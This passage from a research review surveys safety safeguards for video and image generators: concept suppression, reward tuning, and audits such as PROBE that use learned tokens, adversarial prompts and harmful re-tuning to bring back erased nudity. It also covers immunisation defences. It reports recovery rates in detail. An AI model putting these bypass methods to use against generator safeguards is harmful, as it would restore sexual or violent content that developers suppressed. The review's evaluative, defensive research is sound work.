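*From Concepts to Interactions* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tries to suppress only the harmful relation, such as a person stabbing someone with a knife, so that the model can still show a chef slicing bread. If a developer removes knives altogether, the model may show the chef cutting vegetables with bare hands.

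Their method splits the prompt into words and short phrases, such as "man", "knife" and "stab", and treats each as a node in a graph. During generation, it checks which parts of the emerging picture respond to each node. If two nodes affect nearby areas, the link between them is strong:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ / τ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two areas of response and τ is a scaling constant. A small network uses the nodes and links to give each relation a risk score between 0 and 1. The program intervenes only if the average of the highest tenth of these scores passes a threshold. It then weakens the words involved and their influence on the relevant parts of the picture.

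The network learns from pairs of prompts, one unsafe and one safe. In one pair, both prompts describe the same man and woman in a kitchen with a knife and a loaf of bread. The man stabs the woman in the unsafe prompt and slices the bread in the safe one. Training raises the score for the links between "knife", "stab" and "woman", and lowers it for those between "knife", "slice" and "bread".

Gong and colleagues tested the method on two video models. These are the shares of frames with nudity or gore on one of their two prompt sets:

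| Method | Open-Sora, nudity | Open-Sora, gore | Wan 2.2, nudity | Wan 2.2, gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 58.3% | 61.4% | 59.5% | 66.4% |
| SAFREE | 31.7% | 44.7% | 52.7% | 61.2% |
| EraseAnything++ | 17.1% | 27.6% | 45.6% | 52.2% |
| T2VUnlearning | 16.5% | 30.8% | 43.2% | 50.5% |
| Graph-based method | 10.8% | 24.9% | 20.9% | 26.0% |

The advantage on Wan 2.2 may be smaller than it looks, because T2VUnlearning left 43.2% nudity in this test but 18.6% in CLEAR's test on the same model, though the two tests may have used different prompts.

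These rates don't show whether the method can distinguish a stabbing from cooking. To test this, Gong and colleagues wrote 180 new pairs of matched prompts, 60 each for nudity, violence and blood, and ran them on the image generator FLUX.1, not on a video generator. Another AI model checked whether the harmful interaction had disappeared and whether the people and objects common to both prompts were still there. The graph-based method met both conditions in 70.4% of the cases where the original model had shown both the harm and the shared elements, a better result than the three rival methods achieved.

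The measure of false alarms for video is less direct. The risk check wrongly triggered on 12.6% of harmless samples with Wan 2.2 and on none with Open-Sora, and it caught all the unsafe samples with both. A user who has the weights can leave the method out, as with MUTE and CLEAR.

### Safety tuning by preferences and rewards

A developer can also avoid defining each harm by asking people to compare pairs of clips. A reward model then learns a score r for each clip, usually so that the probability that people prefer clip A to clip B is:

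P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the generator to produce clips with higher scores.

*SafeSora* (2024) is a dataset of such human preferences and the source of the safety prompts in several tests of video models. Its developers used it to tune an open video model, VideoCrafter2. A separate program rewrote each prompt to reduce harmful content and add detail, and the untuned VideoCrafter2 made clips from the rewritten prompts. The researchers selected clips with high reward scores, paired them with the original prompts, and trained the model on the pairs. This taught the model to respond to a harmful request as if the user had sent the rewritten version. The experiment is weak evidence about how much harm such tuning can prevent, because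 the researchers ran it to see how the model's output shifted and left a more efficient method to future work.

*VPO* (2025) addresses safety by using preferences to train the program that rewrites prompts, not the video generator. *TeleBoost* (2026) lists safety as one possible reward for a video model, alongside visual quality, motion and accuracy. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) also describes rewards unrelated to safety, such as those for following a camera path or keeping several people recognisable.

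The most detailed safety results come from images. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 without collecting preferences. For each prompt, the model makes several images, and a scoring network measures how well each one matches the text. Training favours images that score above the group's average:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

With an unsafe prompt, this would normally reward the most explicit image. Kumar and colleagues therefore compute a safe direction, v_safe, from the difference between average safe and unsafe descriptions. If a prompt is unsafe, they shift its vector z before scoring:

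z′ = (z + α · v_safe) / ‖z + α · v_safe‖

The model then earns a higher reward for a safer version of what the user requested.

After Kumar and colleagues trained a model mainly on nudity prompts, the share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 18.1%. Violence also fell, from 46.3% to 17.3%, and hate from 44.2% to 16.0%, which suggests one training run can cover harms the developer didn't target. A stricter version reduced the number of exposed body parts to 15, compared with 31 for the main version and 646 for the original model. But it left 33.4% of images inappropriate, so the best results for nudity and for general safety, which the paper's abstract presents together, came from different models.

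The effect on harmless images was mixed. On a test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, though part of that gain probably came from 7,100 training prompts similar to the test. A measure of how far ordinary images differ from real photographs worsened from 37 to 52. Training took about 72 hours of graphics-card time. Tuning a video model the same way would probably take much more, because each attempt means generating a whole clip.

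These methods reduce the need for a list of concepts but don't always remove it. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for instance, a language model writes an unsafe prompt and a safe alternative for each concept. The training data is therefore still built from a list, and removing harms that aren't on it depends on the kind of generalisation that Kumar and colleagues found.

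### Why disinformation is hard to define as a concept

None of these methods could reliably recognise a false news clip that looks harmless. A video of a politician announcing a surrender is a reconstruction if the politician really made the announcement, but it could be dangerous disinformation if not. The prompt and every frame could be identical in both cases.

Concept removal relies on P(c|x), the probability that clip x shows concept c. This works for nudity because nudity is visible in the clip. But whether a clip is false depends on what happened, and whether it deceives anyone depends on the caption, the date and the account that posts it. Two identical clips must get the same P(c|x), even if one appears in a film and the other in a fake news report.

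The graph-based method has a similar problem. It learns from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that differ in one relation, such as slicing bread and stabbing a woman. A true announcement and an invented one may use the same words, in which case nobody could write such a pair. Human raters could look up whether an event took place, but a reward model that sees only the prompt and the clip can't learn to check this, and its training data doesn't cover later events.

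Kundu and colleagues name misinformation as one of the harms of open video models, and their steering method needs no list of concepts. But its safe direction comes from a classifier's labels for finished clips, so it can only capture differences that the classifier detects. Li and colleagues also mention disinformation as a reason for removing concepts. Their tests cover objects, painting styles, nudity, violence, hate and celebrities.

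A developer could use a narrower rule instead, such as removing the faces of well-known politicians. FADE's result with 30 celebrities suggests that this is feasible for a list of names, at least for text-only requests. The rule would also block satire and historical drama depicting these politicians, and it would not prevent videos of an invented flood or protest.

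## Is a removed concept gone, or only hidden?

A nudity rate of zero would show only that a model produced no nudity for one set of prompts, not that it had lost the ability. Fine-tuning may have destroyed what the model learned about naked bodies, or it may only have cut the link between that knowledge and the usual words. In the second case, some other input could bring the nudity back.

The output alone doesn't reveal whether a concept is gone or only hidden. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, point out that an image model produces a coherent picture even from a string of random letters. If a prompt for a dog produces a pleasant picture without a dog, the model may have become unlikely to generate dogs from any input, which they call "destruction-based removal", or the prompt may no longer lead the model to dogs, which they call "guidance-based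 avoidance". In their tests, the image method of Gandikota and colleagues, which T2VUnlearning adapts for video, behaved like avoidance.

### How PROBE looks for residual capacity

Residual capacity is a model's remaining ability to generate a concept that was supposedly removed. Xie and colleagues published PROBE in March 2026 to measure it in video models.

The text encoder first turns each token of a prompt into a vector, and real words use only a tiny part of the space of possible vectors. PROBE searches the rest of that space for a new "word" that makes the altered model produce the removed concept. The model's weights stay frozen during the search, so Xie and colleagues argue that the search can't teach the model anything and that any concept that returns must already have been in the weights.

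The search uses example videos of the concept, which the researchers generated with the original model. They add noise to these videos and adjust the new token until the frozen model removes the noise well. With this goal alone, a token meant to recover dogs might instead represent the grass and leads that often appear in dog videos. PROBE therefore also compares the model's estimate of the clean video with the example video.

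The researchers then put the token into test prompts and compare three rates: the original model's, the rate after removal and the rate after probing. From these one can work out how much of the suppression the probe undid:

share undone = (after probing − after removal) / (original − after removal)

On CogVideoX-2B, for instance, T2VUnlearning cut the nudity rate from 56.1% to 19.6%, and probing raised it to 28.9%. Probing therefore restored 9.3 of the 36.5 percentage points that unlearning had removed, or about 25%.

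### How much nudity came back

| Model | Safeguard | Original | After removal | After probing | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Negative prompt | 56.1% | 42.8% | 56.2% | 100% |
| CogVideoX-2B | SAFREE | 56.1% | 35.2% | 56.2% | 100% |
| CogVideoX-2B | T2VUnlearning | 56.1% | 19.6% | 28.9% | 25% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Negative prompt | 56.1% | 47.1% | 61.8% | 163% |
| CogVideoX-5B | SAFREE | 56.1% | 38.5% | 58.3% | 113% |
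| CogVideoX-5B | T2VUnlearning | 56.1% | 11.1% | 12.4% | 3% |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | Negative prompt | 67.3% | 56.1% | 65.3% | 82% |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | SAFREE | 67.3% | 45.8% | 51.7% | 28% |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | T2VUnlearning | 67.3% | 18.6% | 31.3% | 26% |

Fine-tuning left the least nudity on every model, both before and after probing. Xie and colleagues conclude that safeguards are more robust the deeper they reach into the model. Under negative prompts and SAFREE, nudity rebounded to near-original levels on both CogVideoX models. Xie and colleagues state this as a general result, but it does not hold for SAFREE on Wan 2.2, where the probe undid about the same share of the suppression as it did for fine-tuning. On a second set of prompts for CogVideoX-2B, the probe undid 78% of SAFREE's effect, 31% of the negative prompt's and 10% of T2VUnlearning's.

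A full rebound under negative prompts or SAFREE is also unsurprising. Neither changes the weights, so the model still contains everything it did before, and the probe tests only whether the safeguard can handle an unfamiliar token. Only the T2VUnlearning rows show whether training removed anything.

A learned token can evidently elicit nudity more strongly than an ordinary prompt does, since some shares exceed 100%. Part of the increase may therefore come from the stronger input, and the comparison can't correct for this because the original model's rate comes from ordinary prompts. A later test by Liao and colleagues addresses this by attacking the original model too. With an attack that learns an input much as PROBE does, 61% of clips from the original CogVideoX-2B were unsafe, compared with 33% after T2VUnlearning. With an attack that searches for effective prompts, the figures were 47%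 and 27%. Fine-tuning therefore still cut the share of unsafe clips by over two-fifths under both attacks.

The overall rates don't show how results differed between kinds of nudity. When the fine-tuned CogVideoX-2B was probed, detections of exposed female breasts rose from 377 to 615, compared with 1,003 originally, while detections of female genitals stayed at 48, compared with 213 originally. On CogVideoX-5B, detections of breasts fell slightly after probing, but those of female genitals rose from 6 to 33, compared with 53 originally. The 3% in the table therefore doesn't reflect a substantial return of more explicit content.

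A low nudity rate can also mean that the people have disappeared. Chen and Feng checked the frames in which CogVideoX had originally shown a person. After T2VUnlearning, only 33.4% of them still showed one, and with jailbreak prompts only 9.5% did. The fine-tuned model had a failure rate of only 2% on those jailbreaks, but mostly because it left out the person. Some of the nudity that PROBE recovered may therefore reflect people reappearing in the videos. For example, detections of bare feet on CogVideoX-2B rose from 90 to 199 after probing.

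### Objects, faces and human ratings

Ordinary objects came back less than nudity did. Across ten kinds of object on CogVideoX-2B, an image classifier's top prediction was the removed object 56.2% of the time originally, 7.4% after T2VUnlearning and 10.3% after probing. The rate for golf balls rose from 14.4% to 24.1% with probing, while the rate for garbage trucks stayed at zero. The share of frames with the object among the classifier's top five predictions barely changed, from 26.4% to 26.6%.

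For faces, Xie and colleagues tested T2VUnlearning on two American presidents, using a score where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Person | Original | After removal | After probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Barack Obama | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| CogVideoX-2B | Donald Trump | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Barack Obama | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Donald Trump | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

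On the smaller model, the probe recovered a little of both Trump's and Obama's faces. On the larger model, it failed for Trump. Xie and colleagues describe the result for Obama as a 57.5% relative improvement, but the score remained close to what an unrelated face would get.

The researchers also had people judge whether the concept was recognisable. They describe the judgements as yes-or-no, but some average ratings are above 1, so the scale probably ran from 0 to 2. For nudity on Wan 2.2 with SAFREE, the rating rose from 0.70 to 1.27 after probing, slightly above the original model's 1.25. People therefore saw a complete return, while the detector registered only 28%. With a negative prompt on CogVideoX-5B, the detector's nudity rate rose from 47.1% to 61.8%, but the human rating fell from 1.42 to 1.31.

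In the fine-tuned models, human raters saw less of the removed objects and faces after the probe meant to recover them, even though the automatic scores rose slightly. The human rating fell from 0.70 to 0.52 for objects, and for faces it fell from 0.83 to 0.55 on the smaller model and from 0.35 to 0.13 on the larger one. Xie and colleagues attribute the mismatch to known differences between automatic and human judgement. The raters also didn't agree closely with one another. Their agreement was 0.34 for objects and 0.21 for faces on the smaller model, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The small rises in the automatic scores are still poor evidence that anything recognisable came back, so the evidence that fine-tuned models keep some capacity to produce removed concepts comes mainly from the tests on nudity.

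### Concepts that return partway through a clip

A concept removed from a video generator may be absent from a video's early frames but appear in later ones. Xie and colleagues call this temporal re-emergence. They suggest that traces of the concept survive removal and spread between frames through the transformer's attention layers.

An average over frames can't show this because it ignores the order of the frames. It can also understate how many clips are affected. In Chen and Feng's tests of T2VUnlearning, the detector flagged 10.5% of frames, but 16% of clips had at least one flagged frame. For their own method, the figures were 15.9% and 30%.

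Liao and colleagues report a much wider gap for objects on CogVideoX-2B. After T2VUnlearning, the removed object appeared in 4.4% of frames on average, but 31% of clips showed it in at least one frame. However, the frame and clip figures can't come from the same clips and detector settings. For the original model, they report the object in 83.8% of frames and 73% of clips, and the share of clips that show an object at least once can't be lower than the average share of frames that show it.

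*EraseAnything++* measures re-emergence directly, by following each clip from beginning to end:

drift rate = clips that start clean but show the concept later / clips that start clean

The table gives results for Open-Sora 2. A clip starts clean if the concept is absent from the first tenth of its frames. The share of clips that start clean is an average over all the tests.

| Method | Clips that start clean | Drift, nudity (detailed prompts) | Drift, nudity (short prompts) | Drift, objects |
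|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoEraser | 78.4% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| T2VUnlearning | 85.9% | 7.9% | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| EraseAnything++, first frame only | 88.2% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 24.4% |
| EraseAnything++ | 90.6% | 7.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

The version that removes the concept only from the first frame produced clips that started clean more often than T2VUnlearning's, but on detailed prompts nudity later appeared in nearly a quarter of them. Even with the full method, nudity later appeared in about one in 14 clips that started clean. This rate was higher for prompts where the original model had shown nudity only after the first frame (9.0%) than for those where it had shown nudity from the start (6.3%). FADE varies its correction from frame to frame partly to prevent removed concepts from returning in later frames.

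PROBE's own evidence for re-emergence is weaker. Xie and colleagues average the detector's scores across clips at each position in the clip. For parachutes on CogVideoX-2B, these averages fluctuate under negative prompts and SAFREE but stay near zero under T2VUnlearning. For nudity, Xie and colleagues describe a gradual rise under negative prompts and SAFREE. But with a negative prompt on CogVideoX-2B, the scores typically vary by only about 0.01 around an average of 0.26, which is too little to count as a hidden concept resurfacing. The averaging can also conceal re-emergence that happens at different moments in different clips.

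### What a successful recovery proves

Some of what returns may come from the recovery method rather than the altered model's weights. PROBE builds on textual inversion, which people use to make a frozen model depict something new, such as their own pet. The learned token carries information about the target, which PROBE takes from the original model's videos. An altered model might therefore assemble the concept from related things it can still generate, such as skin and body shapes. Recovery shows that the model can still produce the concept when given a small hint, but not that the original representation survived. For safety, the ability to produce the concept matters more.

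Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) make this limitation explicit in a later audit of image models, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* They tested six removal methods and 13 concepts, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared how the original and altered models responded to matched prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a dog in the same scene, and used a sparse autoencoder to help find the internal features that had weakened after removal. During generation, they then added back the original model's values for a few dozen of these features, without changing the weights or the prompt. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

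Nudity returned in 48–77% of test images for the five methods Shi and colleagues could test, but in no more than 6% with random features, so not just any disturbance of the same size brings it back. Most objects also returned. Monet's style never did, and Pikachu appeared in at most 25% of images. These rates probably overstate how often concepts return, because the researchers report the more successful of two versions of the audit in each case. The detector also counted some images that showed only a texture or part of the concept. The researchers concede that the altered model may be building the concept from the information they supplied.

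*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) searches for starting noise from which an altered image model still reproduces a picture of the removed concept. Because specially constructed noise could itself encode the picture, the study also checks how likely the model would be to draw that noise at random. It finds suitable noise with a high likelihood across many removal methods and categories, and concludes that those methods had not truly erased their concepts.

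### What a failed recovery proves

If one probe fails to recover a removed concept, another may still succeed. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results illustrate it. On HunyuanVideo, T2VUnlearning reduced nudity from 78.6% to 16.7%. The full version of PROBE raised it only to 20.5%, but a simpler version raised it to 27.8%. On CogVideoX-5B, a token learned on the smaller CogVideoX produced slightly more nudity (12.9%) than one learned on CogVideoX-5B itself (12.4%). The 3% recovery on CogVideoX-5B is therefore a minimum.

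Lu and colleagues ran several probes on the same altered image models. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed concept, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. For the "Unfinished picture" column, the altered model finished a picture that the original model had begun. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

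| Removal method | Ordinary prompts | Learned token | Adversarial prompts | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit (UCE) | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| Repeated direct edits (RECE) | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Training against attacks (STEREO) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
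| Training to make the concept unlikely | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All five methods look successful with ordinary prompts. RECE also resists adversarial prompts fairly well, but a learned token recovers the concept more than half the time. The last method rarely completes an unfinished picture of the concept, even though the picture may already contain the concept's outline. Deeper removal seems possible, but the two methods that resist best also do the most damage to unrelated concepts.

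PROBE's video results cover only negative prompts, SAFREE and T2VUnlearning, so they don't show how much residual capacity FADE, CLEAR or EraseAnything++ leaves. Good results against one attack don't reliably predict results against another. The image version of EraseAnything++ let through 23% of attempts with one attack and 86% with another designed for its type of model.

Learning a token requires the weights, and a website that accepts only text gives users no way to enter one. Searching for real words is less reliable. One such search raised the nudity rate of the fine-tuned CogVideoX-2B only from 19.6% to 20.5%, although the prompt search that Liao and colleagues used did better on their test. A learned token can also work against other safeguards on the same model. One learned against T2VUnlearning raised the nudity rate under a negative prompt from 42.8% to 60.0%, and under SAFREE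 from 35.2% to 41.6%. Tokens didn't transfer from CogVideoX to Wan 2.2, where they produced less nudity than ordinary prompts. People who have the weights don't need a token, because they can also train the model further.

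## Does safety tuning survive further training?

Most people who train an open model further want a new style, a recurring character or smoother motion, not the content the developer removed. A safeguard in the weights has to survive this harmless re-tuning as well as deliberate attempts to reverse it. Almost all the experiments on either problem use image generators rather than video generators.

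### Why training can bring a concept back

Re-tuning normally minimises the ordinary training error on new pictures or clips, without the terms that the developer used to suppress a concept. It therefore does not penalise a change to the weights that improves the model on the new material but also restores its ability to generate nudity.

Let L_new be the error on the new material and L_rem the error that the developer minimised to remove the concept. A small training step of size s lowers L_new and changes L_rem by about:

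ΔL_rem ≈ −s · (∇L_new · ∇L_rem)

The step strengthens the removal if the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, and undoes some of it if they point in opposite directions. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) bases a defence on this relation, but gives the condition with its sign reversed.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* that the related concepts a model keeps help it relearn a removed one. For example, a model trained not to generate nudity must still be able to draw skin and women.

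Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, suggest that removal may also hold only within a narrow range of weights. For a single weight, the expected rise in harm after a small random change is roughly:

rise ≈ ½ · curvature · (change)²

If the weights change by 0.1, harm rises by 0.01 when the curvature is 2 and by 1 when it is 200. Existing methods measure harm only at the final weights, so they may end at weights where the curvature is high. However, this argument is based on random changes to the weights, and real re-tuning moves them in a particular direction.

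A model's attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, and ordinary re-tuning hardly changes some of them. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) re-tuned models after concept removal and found that the outputs of these stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads. Part of that closeness may reflect how they chose the heads. Their removal method changes only the other heads, and they report that this makes removal last longer.

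### Harmless re-tuning

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, used the direct edit UCE to remove unsafe content from image generators, then re-tuned the edited models on harmless pictures, such as a set of 1,220 in an anime style. Human raters judged one image for each of 50 risky prompts. These are the counts for FLUX:

| Version of FLUX | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
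|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37 | 11 | 2 |
| Re-tuned only | 38 | 9 | 3 |
| Edited | 43 | 3 | 4 |
| Edited, then re-tuned | 40 | 7 | 3 |

The edit cut the number of unsafe images by eight, and re-tuning reversed half of that cut. After re-tuning, the edited model was only slightly safer than one that had never been edited.

He et al. also report that 12 of the 43 safe outputs changed category. This is impossible given their totals, because only ten outputs were outside the safe category afterwards. They add that no unsafe output changed category and that every undecided one did, so the true number must be between three and seven. The increase from three to seven unsafe images out of 50 could also be partly due to chance.

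The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are harder to interpret because its built-in filter turns some images black. Unsafe images rose from 2 to 8 after re-tuning all the weights, to 11 after LoRA and to 5 after DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Black images fell from 7 in the edited model to 0, 4 and 0 respectively. If every black image hid something unsafe, the combined count went from 9 to 8 after re-tuning all the weights, 15 after LoRA and 5 after DoRA, so only LoRA made the model less safe. This fits poorly with the paper's advice to prefer LoRA for preserving edits, which comes from tests of other edits, such as balancing the gender of people shown in various jobs.

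Larger tests give stronger evidence that harmless re-tuning weakens content removal. Li, Gu and colleagues re-tuned several versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200 steps on each of two harmless image collections, with three runs each. The table shows how often a detector found sexual content. The last column gives the share of the original suppression that re-tuning on the second collection undid. ResAlign, in the bottom row, is their own method.

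| Removal method | Before re-tuning | First collection | Second collection | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.0% | – | – | – |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 52% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 89% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 82% |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 60% |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% | 57% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 19% |

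Of the five older methods, AdvUnlearn initially suppressed the most sexual content, but re-tuning on the second collection undid most of its effect. A test at release would therefore have favoured AdvUnlearn despite this weakness.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared 11 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They re-tuned each model on harmless datasets of 1,000 to 50,000 examples, then ran harmful prompts and had two classifiers judge the images. On a sample of 250 images, the classifiers wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones and missed 11% of the unsafe ones, according to three human raters. Alam and colleagues turn the rise in the harm score, Δh, into a robustness score:

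R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δh))

By this formula, a model whose harm doesn't change scores 0.5. But the published scores can't all come from it. SalUn scored 1.00 after LoRA re-tuning, but its harm score before re-tuning was only 0.2 out of 100, so the formula would give 0.55 even if harm fell to zero. The scores may use a scale on which 1 means no change. They are still useful for ranking the methods, but not for working out how many harmful images came back.

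| Method | Safety at release | All weights, general data | LoRA, general data | All weights, other languages | All weights, art and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE (repeated direct edits) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| UCE (direct edit) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| SalUn | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| EraseDiff | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
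| SPM | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| MACE | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| ScissorHands | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| STEREO | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

RECE kept its safety best overall, while STEREO lost much of its safety when training changed all the weights. In the probes with frozen weights, however, STEREO resisted a learned token far better than RECE. A method that resists unusual inputs may therefore still lose its safety during ordinary training.

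For nine of the 11 methods, re-tuning on text in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi damaged the safety tuning more than re-tuning on general data did. LoRA did less damage than changing all the weights for six methods and more for four, but the LoRA runs were also much shorter.

People who re-tune a model are unlikely to notice that it has lost its safeguards. Image quality improved for all 11 methods after re-tuning, and the images matched their prompts at least as well as before. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes many ordinary users as unaware of the risk. It also warns that companies offering re-tuning as a service face the same problem, so a model can lose its safeguards without leaving a company's servers.

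### Harmful re-tuning

Training on the removed concept restores it faster. Gao and colleagues applied six removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then re-tuned the models on either harmless or sexual images. Before removal, the model had a nudity rate of 97.2%. The table shows average rates across the six methods, with and without meta-unlearning, the protection Gao and colleagues propose.

| Training steps | Harmless images, removal only | Harmless images, with meta-unlearning | Sexual images, removal only | Sexual images, with meta-unlearning |
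|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 0.9% | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 12.3% | 3.3% | 27.3% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 14.4% | 4.5% | 39.7% | 23.7% |
| 200 | 14.4% | 5.0% | 41.7% | 29.5% |
| 300 | 14.8% | 5.0% | 39.6% | 28.9% |

When removal was the only safety tuning, 300 steps of further training on harmless images roughly doubled the nudity rate, and the same number on sexual images raised it sixfold. Most of the increase came within the first 100 steps, though in both cases the rate stayed well below its level before removal. Removal therefore still had some effect, but a model that shows nudity in four out of ten tests isn't much of an obstacle to someone who can generate more images.

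Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger attack in *Concept Score Relearning* and raised the average rate of explicit nudity from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX and from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Training data that is only partly harmful can also undo safety tuning. When Li, Gu and colleagues mixed sexual images into harmless data, most of the older methods came close to the original model's rate once a fifth of the mixture was sexual. Someone who collects web images carelessly could end up with such a mixture.

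### Immunisation as a two-level problem

Immunisation has to block harmful training without blocking the harmless kind, which is difficult because both adjust the same weights. Researchers therefore often set up two linked optimisation problems, one inside the other. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, define them as:

Inner problem: find weights θ that minimise L_safe

Outer problem: starting from those weights, adjust ψ to minimise L_immune

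Here θ covers the whole image network and ψ only the layers that read the prompt. L_safe is the ordinary training error on harmless pictures. L_immune uses pictures of the harmful concept:

L_immune = −E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² + β · Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − nⱼ‖²

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at estimating the noise in harmful pictures. This alone might leave information about the concept inside the network, where later training could use it. To prevent this, the second term pushes the activations zⱼ of every layer j towards random noise nⱼ, and β sets the term's weight. In practice, the program alternates between steps on harmless and harmful pictures.

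Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and pornography, one concept at a time. They also re-tuned models on Van Gogh's style after it had been removed. The model treated with Gandikota and colleagues' removal method produced the style again by step 100. The GIFT model resisted until about step 600, then began to copy its training pictures but couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat.

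For pornography, Abdalla and colleagues show example images after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 training steps. The GIFT model still produced noise or failed images, and it could still learn a harmless concept. An earlier immunisation method, IMMA, also blocked the pornography but made the model worse at learning harmless concepts. The experiment ended at step 2,500, so it doesn't show whether the protection would have lasted longer. The evidence is also a selection of images rather than a measured rate of nudity. The immunisation and the attack used harmful images from the same set of 40, so an attacker with different images might do better.

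Meta-unlearning differs from GIFT in simulating the attack. The developer repeatedly trains a temporary copy on harmful images, then adjusts the real model so that such training would go worse. For one simulated step of size τ, the goal is approximately to minimise:

−L_harm + τ ‖g_harm‖² + τζ (g_harm · g_related)

L_harm is the model's error on harmful images, g_harm is the gradient of that error, and g_related is the gradient of its error on related harmless images. The first term keeps the error on harmful images high. The second makes g_harm small, so each step of an attack changes the model less. The third, with strength ζ, pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so that learning to draw nudity damages related abilities such as drawing women. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. In their example, the model drew no human features for the word "woman" after one step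 of harmful training, but within 12 steps it was drawing women again, at low quality.

In the table above, models with removal alone reached a nudity rate of 27% after 50 steps of harmful fine-tuning, while models with meta-unlearning took between 100 and 200 steps to get there. The rate with meta-unlearning was 60% lower than with removal alone at step 50, but only 27% lower at step 300. Aladawi and colleagues point out that self-destruction affects medical illustrators whose pictures resemble the forbidden ones as well as attackers.

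ResAlign simulates re-tuning too, but mainly to protect against the harmless kind. Li, Gu and colleagues minimise:

H(θ) + α · D(θ) + β · [H(θ′) − H(θ)]

H measures how well the model can make harmful images, D measures how far it departs from the original model on harmless prompts, and θ′ is the set of weights after simulated re-tuning. The last term penalises any harm that re-tuning brings back, and it works much better when the simulation varies. After real re-tuning on the first collection, sexual content appeared in 22.7% of images without the last term, 18.3% with one fixed simulation, 3.2% when the simulation's data varied, and 1.9% when its training settings varied too.

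Li, Xiong and colleagues object that ResAlign depends on the kinds of re-tuning it simulates and may not withstand others. But when ResAlign was tested against two re-tuning methods not included in its training, at most 0.5% of images contained sexual content. The objection also applies to Li, Xiong and colleagues' own method, which picks its stable heads based on three kinds of re-tuning.

None of these results supports a claim of permanent protection. With ResAlign, models produced less sexual content than with rival methods when the training data included harmful images, but they still produced more as the share of harmful images rose. Li, Gu and colleagues think perfect resistance may be impossible, because an attacker can teach the removed concept as if it were new, and these models learn new concepts easily. The three methods can't be ranked by how many training steps they withstood,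 since the tests used different images, training settings and measures of success.

### What may carry over to video

No published study appears to have removed a concept from a video generator, fine-tuned the model again and measured how much of the concept returned. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) describes its changes to a model's weights as "irreversible" and ideal for open-weight models. The method computes a correction from five pairs of safe and unsafe examples and merges it into the weights, so a user can't simply leave it out. But users can still train the merged weights, and in the image tests, further training partly reversed UCE, which also merges its correction into the weights.

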